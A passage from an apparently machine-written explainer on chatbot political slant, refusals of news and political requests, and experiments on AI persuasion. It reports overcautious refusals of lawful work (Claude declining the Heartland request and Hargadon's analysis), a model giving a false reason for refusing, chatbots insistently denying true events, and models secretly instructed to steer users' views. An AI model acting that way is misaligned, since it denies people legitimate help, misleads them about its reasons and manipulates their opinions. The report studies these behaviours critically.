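Both explanations can also be true, since a political operator may look for a gap in coverage and fill it on purpose. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told Huo that there is now a "competition for curation" as campaigns try to shape what chatbots find. The remedy still depends on which cause matters more. If the main problem is a flood of pages from linked sites, a chatbot needs to recognise that the sites are linked and count their claims once. If it is a lack of good coverage, removing the bad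 pages would leave almost nothing, and the honest answer would be that there is little independent reporting on the race.

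## When chatbots refuse or dismiss news and political content

Chatbots refuse some lawful political requests, and they have flatly denied that some of the biggest news events of 2025 and 2026 happened. There is much less evidence that they refuse to summarise articles because they treat the outlet as unreliable, and none of the widely reported cases shows this.

A refusal or dismissal can have at least four causes. The chatbot may classify the source as unreliable, conclude that the event never happened, avoid the topic as political, or treat a particular ruler as off limits. The cause matters because the remedies differ. A web search can correct a chatbot that lacks information about a recent event, but it won't make one write a flyer criticising the king of Thailand.

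### Distrust of the source

In the closest case, which involved a website rather than an article, an employee of the Heartland Institute asked Claude in 2026 for ways to increase the institute's branding on climate-conferences.com, the institute's site. Claude refused. In the reply that Blaze Media published, Claude described the institute as known for "promoting climate change denial" and objected that even design help would make "climate misinformation more polished and persuasive". It offered to help if it had misread the situation.

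Claude gave the organisation and its message as its reason, so this is an example of a chatbot refusing a lawful group because of its views. But the evidence is thin. Donald Kendal, a Heartland director, heard the story from a colleague. He quotes one reply from a longer conversation without giving its date or the version of Claude. He also doesn't report repeating the request or trying it for an environmental group.

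Claude's reasoning would also rule out a lot of ordinary work, because any good designer makes a client's message more persuasive. A chatbot that applied this test consistently would have to judge whether each client's message was true before helping with its design.

In *LLMs and Protected Narratives* (2026), Steve Hargadon describes asking Claude in May 2026 to analyse the mRNA Covid vaccines using instructions he had written for sceptical investigations. The instructions tell a model to look for omitted data, conflicts of interest and abandoned follow-up. Claude refused, called them "a conclusion machine", and offered to write a critical assessment on its own terms. It wrote a report after about three hours of argument, but Hargadon thought the report still protected the mainstream view.

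When Hargadon gave Claude the same task through the developer interface, it listed the contested claims and rated them as weak. This is one user's anecdote, and he acknowledges that the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, since the model version, system prompt and wording all changed. Claude also told him that it would freely apply the same method to Russia's reasons for invading Ukraine. He sees this as evidence of a double standard, but he doesn't describe testing Claude's prediction about itself.

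Malia Marks, a doctoral student at Cambridge, asked ChatGPT how the *New York Post*, a conservative newspaper, would receive her column about political bias in the journal *Nature*. According to Fox News, ChatGPT answered the question and said the column would suit the paper, but warned that publishing there would reduce her credibility "in academic or cross-partisan circles". The warning could be prejudice against the *Post* or an accurate forecast of how academics would react.

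A chatbot may also fail to summarise a linked article because the newspaper has blocked the chatbot's access. An early study by Oxford University's Reuters Institute found that such blocks heavily influenced ChatGPT's news answers, and that identical prompts gave different results over time for reasons users couldn't see.

Some older evidence suggests that chatbots were too willing to answer. In a test published by the Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 news articles and never declined to answer, while Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. The test involved identifying articles, not summarising them, but it shows how much chatbots can differ in how readily they decline.

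### Real events that chatbots called false

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Wired asked four AI products about the raid that morning, and two denied that it had happened. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and the AI search service Perplexity said that "credible reporting" did not support the premise of the question. Claude first answered that no such event had happened as of its knowledge cutoff in January 2025, but then searched the web, found ten news sources ranging from NBC News to Breitbart, and gave a correct account. Gemini also answered correctly.

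A knowledge cutoff can lead to such a denial in several steps:

1. **Training ends.** The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, and Maduro was still president in everything it had learned.
2. **The chatbot doesn't search.** Searching costs money and slows the answer, so automated software decides which questions need it. In Perplexity's case, a spokesman told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it less computing power.
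3. **The model falls back on its training data.** It finds many reports of Maduro in office and none of his capture.
4. **The model treats the missing reports as evidence.** It reasons that the whole world would have reported such an event, so the event can't have happened.
5. **The model explains the user's mistake.** ChatGPT suggested "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation" as possible sources of the confusion.
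6. **The denial becomes part of the conversation.** Each new reply continues the text so far, which probably makes the model more likely to defend what it has already written.

A chatbot makes an error of probability when it treats the lack of reports in its training data as evidence against an event after its training cutoff. If US forces had captured Maduro before the cutoff, the data would almost certainly contain reports of it, so their absence would be strong evidence against the claim. But the data would look the same whether or not US forces captured him after the cutoff, so the lack of reports should not change the chatbot's estimate of how likely a later capture is.

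Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially gives the capture a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49. Finding no reports in its training data should leave that figure unchanged. If users are 50 times as likely to ask such a question when the event is real as when it isn't, the odds rise to 50 to 49, or about even. A sceptical model therefore has good reason to search or admit uncertainty, and none to tell the user that nothing happened.

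The training cutoff alone doesn't explain the failure, though. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the search probably made the difference. Wired had called the original answers "expected behavior" for a model with a cutoff. The researchers call them a product defect, because the companies advertise web search as how their chatbots stay current. The researchers' view seems fair for a direct question about the day's biggest news story.

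The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem within hours. But it came back in April 2026, when a blogger at In That Howling Infinite mentioned Maduro's capture in passing while discussing American foreign policy, and ChatGPT insisted that he was still in Caracas. A passing mention may be less likely to trigger a search than a direct question.

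In That Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* reproduces the argument that followed. The author listed outlets that had reported the capture, including CNN, ABC News, Al Jazeera and NPR. ChatGPT replied that the list might come from "synthetic results", vandalised Wikipedia pages or fake articles. The author had given only the outlets' names, without links or text. A careful chatbot shouldn't accept that as proof, but ChatGPT should have offered to check.

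ChatGPT described CNN and the other outlets as authoritative, but it dismissed their reports as fake because it had already classified the event as impossible. Read on its own, that reply could be misread as distrust of CNN. Before treating such a reply as evidence of source preference, an investigator would need to know whether the chatbot could confirm the event.

### The denials of Charlie Kirk's killing

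A gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a prominent conservative activist, at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. The next day, Perplexity's X account told a user that Kirk was "still alive", according to the AI Incident Database. Engadget reported that Grok called video of the shooting a "meme edit". Grok later wrote that officials had confirmed the death, but according to Futurism, it then called the reports "satirical".

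Grok had already acknowledged the official confirmation, so a knowledge cutoff can't fully explain its answers. It seems to have failed to weigh conflicting claims. A chatbot that reads live posts during a breaking story will also read jokes, rumours and mistaken denials.

In December, almost three months after Kirk's assassination, ChatGPT was still denying it, according to Media Research Center (MRC) Free Speech America. MRC researchers asked about the killing on four consecutive days and got repeated denials, though a single search would have confirmed it by then. (Fox News dates the denials to January, but that is when MRC published its report.)

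MRC treats this as political bias, pointing out that ChatGPT cited Reuters and Al Jazeera in support of an accusation against Pete Hegseth, Trump's secretary of war, that MRC considers false. The contrast could reflect bias, but it would also arise if ChatGPT had searched the web for one question and not the other. To tell which explanation is right, MRC would have needed to ask about comparable events involving the left and record when ChatGPT searched.

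In *Beware of feel-good fake and AI bloopers*, the conservative columnist Ruthie Blum describes getting a similar denial from ChatGPT. She had asked it for four debunked stories about Kirk's killing, and it made up four. When she asked whether they were real, it replied that Kirk "has not, in fact, been assassinated". She gave it the date of his death, and it apologised and agreed. This was better than arguing with her, but ChatGPT may simply have deferred to her, and a chatbot that accepts every correction would also accept false ones.

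Outdated information explains the known denials more simply than political slant does. Slant should produce denials mostly of news that one side cares about, but these cases involve politicians on both the left and the right. In April 2026 ChatGPT insisted to the writer Abe Gurko that Eric Adams was still mayor of New York, although Zohran Mamdani, a left-wing Democrat, had taken office in January. It also denied that Sanae Takaichi, a conservative, was prime minister of Japan. A few anecdotes can't rule out a political lean, however.

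Chatbots have some reason to be sceptical of dramatic news. Dirga (2026) found in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* that many viral images of Maduro's arrest were AI-generated or manipulated. A chatbot would have been right to reject those images, as long as it still accepted that the arrest had happened.

### Avoiding politics altogether

In March 2024, Google restricted Gemini from answering election questions and had it direct users to Google Search instead. India, the United States and many other countries held elections that year. Press reports a year later found that Google was still limiting Gemini's answers to political questions.

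By 2026 Gemini was answering at least some of these questions, including Fox News' question about Graham Platner's Senate campaign and those in Forum AI's test. Google did not mention any limit on election topics in its statement to Fox. It therefore seems to have lifted the blanket restriction, at least in the United States, though it may still limit some narrower questions.

A chatbot can discuss politics and still decline to take sides, as Gemini and Claude did when researchers gave them political quizzes. The best recent data on this comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. In March 2026, the Board asked ten models from six companies, including Meta, about political leaders and institutions.

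Some questions required a yes or no answer, such as whether the user should support the Japanese government. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that no simple yes or no was appropriate, while Grok 4 Fast replied "No". Overall, the models refused 41% of the opinion requests. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash refused especially often, while Grok 4 Fast, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and two DeepSeek models almost never did.

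These refusals aren't necessarily a fault. The Board counted an answer as a refusal if it gave reasons on both sides without a verdict, and many people would prefer such an answer. The overall refusal rate was also the same for governments that punish criticism and those that tolerate it. The models that declined to give opinions mostly did so regardless of the government, which is easier to defend than declining only for some governments.

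### Rulers whom chatbots won't criticise

The Board found a double standard when it asked models for criticism instead of opinions. It compared five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each place, it asked the models to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets, such as the head of state or the government as a whole, and repeated each request five times.

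On average, the models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. Because the study covered only ten places, the true figure could plausibly be from about 3 to 27 times.

The averages combine very different models. The Board gives these refusal rates for eight of the ten:

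| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused a fair number of requests but treated the two groups almost equally. Google's two models behaved so differently that a single company policy probably doesn't explain Gemini 3 Pro's gap. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast show that a developer can build a model without the double standard.

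Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia or King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. Some of these refusals included the explanation that it could not write such material about any political leader, which its flyers about Trump contradict. A user who asked only about Xi would have no way of knowing that this explanation was false.

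National law doesn't fully explain which rulers the models refused to criticise. Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. But Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote all five flyers against President Erdoğan of Turkey, which also enforces laws against insulting its head of state.

Taiwan is an exception in the other direction. It protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. The Board appears to have swapped the Google and DeepSeek rows in its Taiwan figures, which match the overall rates only if the rows are switched back. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused a quarter of the Taiwan requests and neither Google model refused more than 5%. One possible reason for the refusals is that much of what people write about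 Taiwan concerns its dispute with China, but the Board didn't test this.

The Board worries that the models extend repressive laws to people in free countries, such as demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest about events in China. Its test differed somewhat from that example. The Board sent its requests from Australia, but the flyer prompt placed the protest in the country concerned and didn't include the user's location. Thai police could arrest someone in Bangkok for handing out a flyer against the king, so some refusals may reflect concern for the user's safety.

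The models' explanations for another set of answers support this reading. Among answers that found no good reasons to protest, 57% of those about restrictive governments mentioned risk, compared with 12% of those about permissive governments. The Board could test the safety explanation by adding "the protest is in Brisbane" to the prompt. If the gap disappeared, the models were probably responding to danger, but if it stayed, the Board's worry would be much better founded.

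Safety can't explain all of this behaviour, however. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the Chinese authorities favourably in all 60 of its answers to opinion questions about them, including whether they had done a good job. Training data may also play a part. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that people don't generally consider China one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers think governments shape models indirectly through the text available in their languages, though they found no evidence that any government intended to.

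In *Chilling Political Dissent*, the legal scholar Clay Calvert (2026) calls the Board's finding a "real" problem but considers the Federal Trade Commission's fear of hidden ideological steering speculative. The two concerns are compatible, though. The Board's study can't show whether chatbots refuse the American right more often than the American left, because Trump was the only American politician it named. Its evidence of systematic refusals is about foreign governments, and the conservative complaint still relies on cases like Heartland's.

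### Should a chatbot summarise a text it distrusts?

Chatbots can be too ready to accept false claims. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the two chatbots repeated invented facts from a blog post that a BBC journalist had written as a test. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

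The main argument for declining to summarise a dubious article is that a summary can turn a clumsy hoax into clear, confident prose. It can also remove the strange web address or sloppy layout that would have made a reader suspicious, and people may forward the summary without the original.

But a chatbot can summarise a claim without endorsing it. "According to the article, the mayor has resigned" can be an accurate summary even if the mayor is still in office. The chatbots that the BBC journalist fooled went wrong by presenting his inventions as facts. If they had attributed the claims to his blog, readers could at least have judged the source.

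Refusing also denies help to people with good reasons to ask. A fact-checker needs to know what a false article claims, and a campaign needs to understand its opponents. Someone whose uncle has sent them a long article about vaccines may want a summary before replying. These people already have the text, so a refusal doesn't keep it from them. If the chatbot mistakes a true story for a false one, as with Maduro, a refusal withholds accurate news.

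A chatbot can compromise by adding a warning to its summary, but the value of the warning depends on its content and on how evenly the chatbot applies such warnings. Michigan voters would have benefited from learning that the Kalamazoo Beacon had published only stories about one candidate. A vague note that an outlet "may be biased" tells them very little. If a chatbot added such notes to right-leaning outlets more often than to equally reliable left-leaning ones, the warnings would themselves be slanted. A mistaken warning can also do more harm than no warning. On the morning of Maduro's capture, a note that the story was probably misinformation would have misled readers about its most important fact.

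A plain summary avoids these problems and gives users what they asked for. But some readers will take the lack of a warning as approval, especially when the article offers medical advice or imitates a trusted newspaper.

The best default is therefore to summarize the article and attribute its claims to it. If the chatbot has a specific reason for doubt that it has checked, such as a search showing that the outlet is an imitation, it should add a warning that states the reason. If the event may have happened after its training cutoff, it should search or say that it can't confirm the story. In both cases, it should still give the summary.

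Refusal becomes easier to justify as a request moves from help understanding a text towards help spreading it. A chatbot could reasonably summarise a fake news story and then refuse to write fifty more in the same style for fake local newspapers. The Heartland request falls between these cases. It was for promotion, but by a lawful group publicising its own conference site under its own name. The argument for helping is therefore strong, even for someone who thinks the institute is wrong about the climate.

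### How to test whether the outlet's name matters

A fair test of whether a chatbot refuses articles because of their source would give it the same article under different outlets' names and ask for a summary each time. Existing experiments have used most elements of this design. Khan and colleagues swapped the outlets' names on news articles and measured which article a model chose. Liao and Cao changed the masthead and measured whether the model rated the outlet as credible. The Oversight Board kept the request the same, changed its target and counted refusals. None of the three measured whether a model would summarise an article under one outlet's name but refuse it under another's.

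To test whether chatbots distrust particular news outlets, researchers should compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar reliability ratings, along with an invented one. Some articles should describe events before the model's cutoff and others should describe events after it, and researchers should test each article with web search on and off. They should paste in the full text, because if they give only a link, a block or paywall could be mistaken for distrust of the outlet. They should also use the consumer apps, since system prompts can change the result.

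Researchers would need to score more than refusals, because a model might summarise every article but add warnings to only some, or describe one outlet's claims as facts and another's as allegations. Graders should rate the summaries for accuracy and tone without seeing the outlet's name, so any mention of it should first be removed from the text.

Such a test would also have to be large, because refusals to summarise are probably rare. If a model refused 1% of the time, researchers would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. To reliably detect a difference between a 1% refusal rate for left-leaning outlets and a 3% rate for right-leaning ones, they would need roughly 800 runs for each group.

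## Does slant in chatbot answers change what people think?

Experiments show that one conversation with a chatbot that argues for a political position can change people's opinions, and part of that change can last at least a month. But ordinary chatbots are less slanted than those in most of these experiments, and few people often discuss politics with one. When a chatbot slipped political arguments into its everyday conversations with people for eight weeks, their opinions hardly changed.

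### How many people see the answers

In 2025, 9% of US adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and 75% never did, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. In a differently worded survey in February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% used chatbots to get news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a small rise since 2025.

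Worldwide, 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source, according to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Most of the growth came from outside the richest English-speaking countries. Press Gazette reports that the institute found no rise in the United States or the United Kingdom, which doesn't quite match Pew's result.

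Many more people see AI-written text without looking for it. In the US, 77% of adults say they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The experiments below mostly tested conversations, so they provide little evidence about the effects of these summaries.

Fewer people use chatbots for election information. Just before the November 2026 midterms, 8% of US adults were using them for information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of these people, 76% looked up candidates' positions and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). That 40% is about 3% of all US adults.

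Verasight asked a broader question than Pew in *Views on AI in elections* (2026) and got a much higher figure. 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally. Both results can be right, because someone who once asked a chatbot what a tariff is would count in Verasight's survey but not in Pew's.

Most of these users could check a chatbot's answer, because most chatbots now link to sources. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. Most of that gap is because only 9% of people in those countries use chatbots for news. Among those who do, the figures imply that a little under half always or often open the source. People tend to overstate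 habits like this, so the true share is probably lower.

### Conversations with slanted models

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talked with a version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while a third group got a neutral version. None of the participants knew that the model might be slanted. They each sent three to 20 messages, about five on average.

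In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On policies that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked with the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift as Democrats who talked with the neutral one. Republicans who talked with the liberal model had about 2.2 times the odds of a more liberal shift.

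In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services, then revised the budget after the chatbot commented on it. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. So each model influenced people from the opposing party, at least on subjects where they didn't already have firm views. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the conversation, so their study doesn't show whether the effects lasted.

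The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative model's answers focused more on safety and the liberal model's more on fairness. Ordinary chatbots can slant in the same way, so the experiment is more relevant to them than if the models had lectured people.

But the slant was far stronger than in ordinary products. On the Political Compass, the neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the propositions, compared with 6% for the conservative model and none for the liberal model. Even GPT-5.5, the most one-sided model in the Washington Post's test, seldom took a solidly left-wing position without special instructions.

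On policies that liberals usually support, the neutral model, which had no added slant, moved both Democrats and Republicans so far to the left that the liberal model had no further effect. The model's own lean may have caused this shift, or people may have liked the policies more once they knew what they were. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group that learned about the policies some other way.

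### Models told to persuade

The largest experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot can be when instructed to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They told the model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average.

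The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's views 11.8 points more than a control group's. Other leading models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, shifted them by about 9 to 11 points. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so people were persuaded partly by false claims.

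This study suggests how an ordinary chatbot answer might influence people, because a chatbot that mostly mentions facts favouring one side supplies the same kind of material as the chatbots in the study, but less of it. The study can't show what effect ordinary answers have, since ordinary chatbots don't set out to persuade people.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Participants in these experiments had to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when participants don't have to. They built their own chatbot service on commercial models and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

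For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of the participants used a chatbot with secret instructions about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two against the user's existing view, at most once per conversation. The other participants used the same service without the instructions. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

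Before the experiment, the team also tested slanted answers by paying participants to raise the subject of social media. Some got a favourable account of it and others a balanced one. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's opinions vary.

| What the chatbot did | Shift in opinion |
| --- | --- |
| Slipped in arguments about basic income for eight weeks | 0.034 |
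| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | 0.36, measured immediately |
| Gave a favourable account of social media when asked about it | 0.17, and 0.10 three weeks later |

In an imaginary referendum on a $1,500 monthly payment, the hidden arguments would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have moved it by 21 points. Both shifts were away from people's prior views, which the chatbots had argued against.

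Part of the gap comes from timing, because the team measured the open conversation's effect before it could fade. If it faded as much as GPT-4o's effect did in Britain, it would fall to about 0.14 after a month. The open conversation would still be about four times as effective as eight weeks of hidden arguments, though this comparison is rough because it spans different countries and issues.

The hidden arguments failed partly because they were rare. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it mentioned, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the failure, because participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings got more than twice as many of these arguments as those with the fewest, yet were no more persuaded. A passing mention may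 be too weak to persuade people.

This is good evidence against the idea that a company could quietly turn millions of people towards a policy by editing a system prompt. It is weaker evidence about everyday slant, because ordinary chatbots seldom bring up politics unprompted. Grok did in May 2025, when it inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball. But chatbots' slant mostly shows when a user asks about politics. The social media test is closer to that situation because it compared a one-sided answer with a balanced one, and its effect was five times that of the hidden arguments. However, the participants were paid to have that conversation, and social media isn't a party-political subject.

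Chatbot conversations about elections seem to be uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Claude's US users in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% of conversations concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Conversations about politics, policy or social issues in general made up 5.75%. That is enough for slant to reach people, though probably those who follow politics most closely and are hardest to persuade.

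### Whether noticing the slant protects people

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people who talked with a slanted model recognised the slant, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. This bears on many proposals for disclosure, which assume that people who know about a slant can allow for it. But the two groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference, and people who notice a slant may differ in other ways from those who don't. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people seemed slightly less affected, but only in some comparisons.

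Velez and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 with contrary findings. One reports that chatbots persuade less when people perceive them as politically biased, and the other that a brief lesson in AI literacy helps protect people. It is therefore unclear how much knowing about a slant protects people. If it offers little protection, disclosure could still help people choose a different chatbot, but it wouldn't do much for those who kept using the same one.

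Velez and colleagues argue that companies also have a commercial reason not to steer users, because users notice. Participants who got the hidden arguments were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it. But they used it about as much as everyone else during the experiment, so the deterrent looks weak.

### Taking partisan wording out of the news

If slanted text puts readers off, having a model rewrite it might win them back. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested this by having OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning US news channel. They chose the headlines that conservatives in a pilot trusted least.

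In the first experiment, the model only replaced loaded words in headlines with milder ones. In "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", for example, it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". The 176 Republican participants trusted the new headlines no more than the originals.

In the second experiment, the model could also change the framing, so that the policy was now "viewed as permitting discrimination". Trust rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale among conservatives and by 0.16 points among liberals.

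The result suggests that framing matters more than vocabulary, which fits Fisher and colleagues' finding about emphasis. But the second rewrite wasn't neutral, because Feroz and Kunst had told the model to use "a conservative communication style". When other conservatives compared the rewrites with the originals, they judged 38% of the time that a factual claim had changed, so some of the extra trust may have come from a weaker claim. The experiment measured trust in headlines and willingness to consider their arguments, not whether anyone changed their mind about civil rights.

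Feroz and Kunst also had AI models stand in for the participants. These simulated readers responded strongly even to the word swaps that had no effect on people. A developer who tested a fix for slant only on simulated readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that it worked.

### From slant to harm

Several things have to happen before a slanted answer damages an election, and the evidence that they happen is uneven. Researchers who measure slant often move quickly to warnings about democracy. Kumar and colleagues, for example, write that the partisan associations they found in models "pose democratic risks", but they tested only models and left the effects on beliefs and behaviour to future work.

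| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Chatbot answers lean to one side | Good for most leading chatbots, though the size of the lean depends on the test |
| People ask chatbots about politics | Good, but only a minority do so regularly |
| A chatbot that argues for one side changes opinions | Strong |
| The milder slant of ordinary products changes opinions | Weak and indirect |
| The changes last | Partial: some effects survive for weeks, and hidden arguments didn't build up over eight weeks |
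| The changes push voters the same way | Doubtful, since some chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking |
| The changes alter votes | Not tested in these experiments |
| The altered votes harm democracy | Partly a question of values |

The fourth step has the weakest support because most of the persuasion experiments skip it, starting instead with a model that researchers have told to take a side.

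Suppose that all of the 8% of adults who used chatbots for election information were pushed in the same direction. If each shifted as much as people did after the open conversation about basic income, support among all adults would change by about 1.7 percentage points, enough to decide a close race. If each shifted as much as people did after the hidden arguments, support would change by less than a tenth of a point. Both rough estimates are probably too high for a contest between well-known candidates, because Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a subject on which opinions should be easy to change.

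The best reason to take everyday slant seriously comes from older media. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Those viewers were watching television in their daily lives, not discussing politics on instruction in an experiment. But people who watch a news channel get hours of political coverage, while most chatbot users get a few political answers among many on other subjects. The comparison will become much closer if people come to rely on chatbots for news as they once relied on television.

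As for the last step, changing someone's vote isn't harmful in itself, since newspapers and campaigns try to do it every day. It is easier to call it harm if the chatbot misleads people or hides a company's aims, or if a few companies' products push a large part of the electorate the same way. (Whether a hidden slant injures consumers in the legal sense is a separate matter.)

### Harm to news outlets

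A chatbot could also hurt the outlets it rates as unreliable, by damaging their reputations or by sending them fewer readers. About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is, according to the Reuters Institute, and many models rate right-leaning outlets lower than professional raters do. If users believe those ratings, some outlets will lose trust that they deserve. Many users might believe them, since 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots. None of the experiments above measured whether people think less of an outlet after a chatbot has criticised it.

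The evidence on lost readers is better, but it concerns publishers in general. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that people who saw an AI summary in their search results in March 2025 were less likely to click through to other websites. That would hurt left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers alike. To show that chatbots' preference for certain sources reduces particular outlets' readership, researchers would have to compare how many readers chatbots send to equally reliable outlets on the left and right that cover the same stories, excluding any that block AI companies' crawlers.

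## Can a chatbot be made neutral, and what developers have tried

Even a small effect on opinion gives developers a reason to reduce slant. They can get a chatbot to treat opposing requests almost equally, but they can't make it neutral in every sense, because some senses conflict. The best published results come from tests that developers designed and graded themselves, and models that do well on them still lean left in some outside tests.

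### Where the slant comes from

Slant can enter through the training text, preference training, the system prompt or retrieval. There is evidence that each matters, but nobody has measured how much each contributes in today's leading chatbots.

Brookings attributes chatbots' political slant to their training text, and says a plurality of that text comes from Reddit, whose users lean left, and Wikipedia. Outsiders can't confirm this, so experiments are better evidence. In 2023 the computer scientist Shangbin Feng and colleagues gave small language models extra training on left-leaning or right-leaning news and forum posts. The models' answers to the Political Compass test moved towards the politics of the text, though most shifts were small.

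Also in 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. OpenAI models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people than models that had only learned to predict text did. That suggests the feedback training added to the lean. But models without that training often give incoherent answers to surveys, so it's hard to tell how much they leaned to begin with.

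Gab's chatbot Arya is a more recent example of how far a developer can shift a model's politics by further training. Gab's tuning put Arya at the far right of the Brookings quizzes. The tuning may also have damaged the model, since Arya sometimes garbled the answer options into phrases such as "ly agreeStrong". The case shows that later training can override any lean a model picks up from its original training text, but not that later training caused the left-wing lean usually found in chatbots.

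How much retrieval matters depends on the question. Answers from Truth Social's Truth Search, which runs on Perplexity's search service, leaned left even though it cited conservative sources. Many of the cited articles were barely related to the question, so they probably had little effect on the answer. But when the question is about a local election, the pages a chatbot finds may supply almost everything it says about the candidates.

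NewsGuard's September 2026 audit covered six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that resemble local newspapers. According to Novaknown, the left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks published far more often. A chatbot with no political preference could therefore have cited them more. Results also varied by chatbot, with ChatGPT citing a partisan site in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%.

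The system prompt may be the easiest of the four to change. In the LessWrong rerun, removing the Washington Post's instructions nearly halved GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall and his co-authors used a small change to the prompt to get many models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. These results are encouraging, but changing the prompt can also put a slant back.

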